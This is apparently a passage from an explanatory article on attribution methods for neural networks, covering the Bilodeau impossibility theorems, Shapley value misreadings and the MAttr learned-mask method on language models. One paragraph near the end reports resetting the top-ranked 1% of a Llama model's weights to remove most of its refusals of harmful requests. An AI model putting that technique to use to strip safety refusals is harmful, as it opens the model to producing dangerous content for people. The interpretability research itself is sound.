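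Software errors can also affect the result. In the 2018 study, randomising even the early layers did not change the maps from guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug caused this, though the method is insensitive to the later layers even when implemented correctly.

### The impossibility theorems

The tests so far ask whether scores reflect the network at all. The impossibility theorems by Bilodeau and colleagues, which the first section introduced, concern a narrower use: predicting how the output responds to changes near the input. A model with one feature is enough to see why complete methods can fail at this. Completeness fixes the feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), so the score depends only on the output at two points. With a reference of 0 and an input of 1:

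| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| x + 4·ReLU(0.5 − x) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The first three models have the same score, but raising x slightly would raise the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and lower the third's. The first and last models behave identically near the input, yet their scores have opposite signs. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output.

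With several features, completeness determines only the sum of their scores. The theorems therefore also require linearity, in a narrower sense than the axiom of that name in the previous section. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. For such models, the problem reduces to the one-feature case. SHAP values and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements.

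Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on a statistical test. The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls, and sees only the scores. The quality of the test depends on two numbers:

- Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it.
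- Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that the user correctly rejects the first.

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p, which add up to 1. If a rising model and a falling model have the same scores, the user must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability q for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q, so their sum can't exceed 1 either, and in the worst case the scores are no better than random guessing.

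The result depends on three conditions:

- **The reference.** The feature must be able to vary over an interval around its actual value, and the reference must lie outside the range the user asks about. For a background set, one example outside that range is enough.
- **The model class.** It must contain models that match any given behaviour near the input and then continue in many different ways further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this. Linear models can't, and for them most attribution methods give the right answer.
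- **The user's knowledge.** The user must have nothing to go on except the scores. Strong assumptions about the training process or the data could rule out the misleading models.

DeepLIFT is not strictly covered, because its scores depend on how the network is wired and it can violate the linearity condition. But it is complete, so its scores for the four models in the table are still the same as those of any other complete method.

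Training may rarely produce the worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied other cases. They show that the methods give wrong answers with substantial probability on average over a family of simple polynomial models, and they found failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. The problem therefore isn't limited to artificial examples, although how often it occurs will depend on the model and the question.

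SHAP and DeepLIFT measure contributions, not sensitivity to small changes, but people also use the scores to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. A Shapley value is an average, so it can also be zero because opposite effects cancel. Suppose there are two rules, and one of them raises the result by 1 when used alone but lowers it by 1 when added to the other. Its Shapley value is zero, yet dropping it when both rules are in place would raise the result by 1.

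Running the model directly on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, can take little computation. To find out how a credit score affects one applicant's predicted risk, a user could try 20 values of the score and keep the other inputs fixed. This takes 20 forward passes, less computation than integrated gradients usually needs. The method becomes impractical only when the question involves combinations of many features.

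### Learned masks on language models

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) propose a method that learns its scores by training. They argue that the theorems don't apply to it because it satisfies neither completeness nor linearity, but a method can violate both conditions and still be useless. Their better argument is that the method directly optimises a task that the user defines, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

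The method, MAttr for short, scores a language model's internal components instead of its input features. Each training example is a pair of similar prompts with different correct answers, so the second prompt acts as a reference. Training works as follows:

1. Start with a score of zero for every component.
2. Draw an example and a random number k.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
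4. Run the model with each component's value blended between the two prompts. A weight of 1 keeps the value the component computes in this run, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its value on the second prompt.
5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours the first prompt's answer more strongly.

Because k varies, the training produces a single ranking that should work whether the user keeps few or many components. The method is closely related to integrated gradients. The researchers prove that after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are essentially integrated gradients minus their average, with more weight on the middle of the path than on its ends.

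They compared MAttr with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which combines four language models and several tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, into 12 test cases. The test keeps a method's top-ranked components, replaces the others with their values on the second prompt, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the first answer. It repeats this for shares from 0.1% to 100% of the components. For tests on whole components, such as attention heads, the methods needed this much computation per task:

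| Method | Examples | Backward passes per example | Total backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 | 1 | 100–1,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 100–1,000 | 5–30 | 500–30,000 |
| MAttr | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Two older mask-learning methods | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

MAttr did significantly better than every other method tested, on both components and the connections between them. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard for connections, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. Expected gradients and AttnLRP, two of the stronger alternatives, ranked components much as MAttr did. The weaker gradient-based methods ranked attention heads similarly to MAttr but ranked MLP blocks, the layers between them, very differently.

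On the main score, a value of 1 means that the remaining components favor the first answer as strongly as the full model does, and an average of 5.6 means that they favor it far more strongly. A method can achieve this by dropping components that push the output toward the other answer. That is a legitimate goal, but a complete attribution instead accounts for the model's actual output. The score also gives little weight to small sets of components, and even a random ranking gets about 0.25.

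Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still ranks the first answer higher and gives more weight to small sets. Integrated gradients did much better against MAttr on this measure. MAttr was ahead for some types of component and close behind for others. Training MAttr with more small values of k put it ahead but lowered its main score.

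They also used expected gradients and MAttr to find the weights that make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refuse harmful requests. For each method, they reset the top-ranked 1% of the weights to their values before the model learned to follow instructions, which removed most of the refusals in both cases. MAttr separated refusal from the model's other abilities much better. The model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 74.7% to 71.7% with MAttr's ranking and to 47.5% with the ranking from expected gradients.

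This evidence is indirect for users of DeepLIFT and SHAP. The comparison includes neither DeepLIFT nor DeltaTrace, which was tested on input tokens instead. MAttr also had an advantage in the main test, because it was trained to maximise the same difference between answers that the test measures. It learns one ranking for a whole task from hundreds of examples, so it can't directly replace a method that explains a single prediction with one backward pass.
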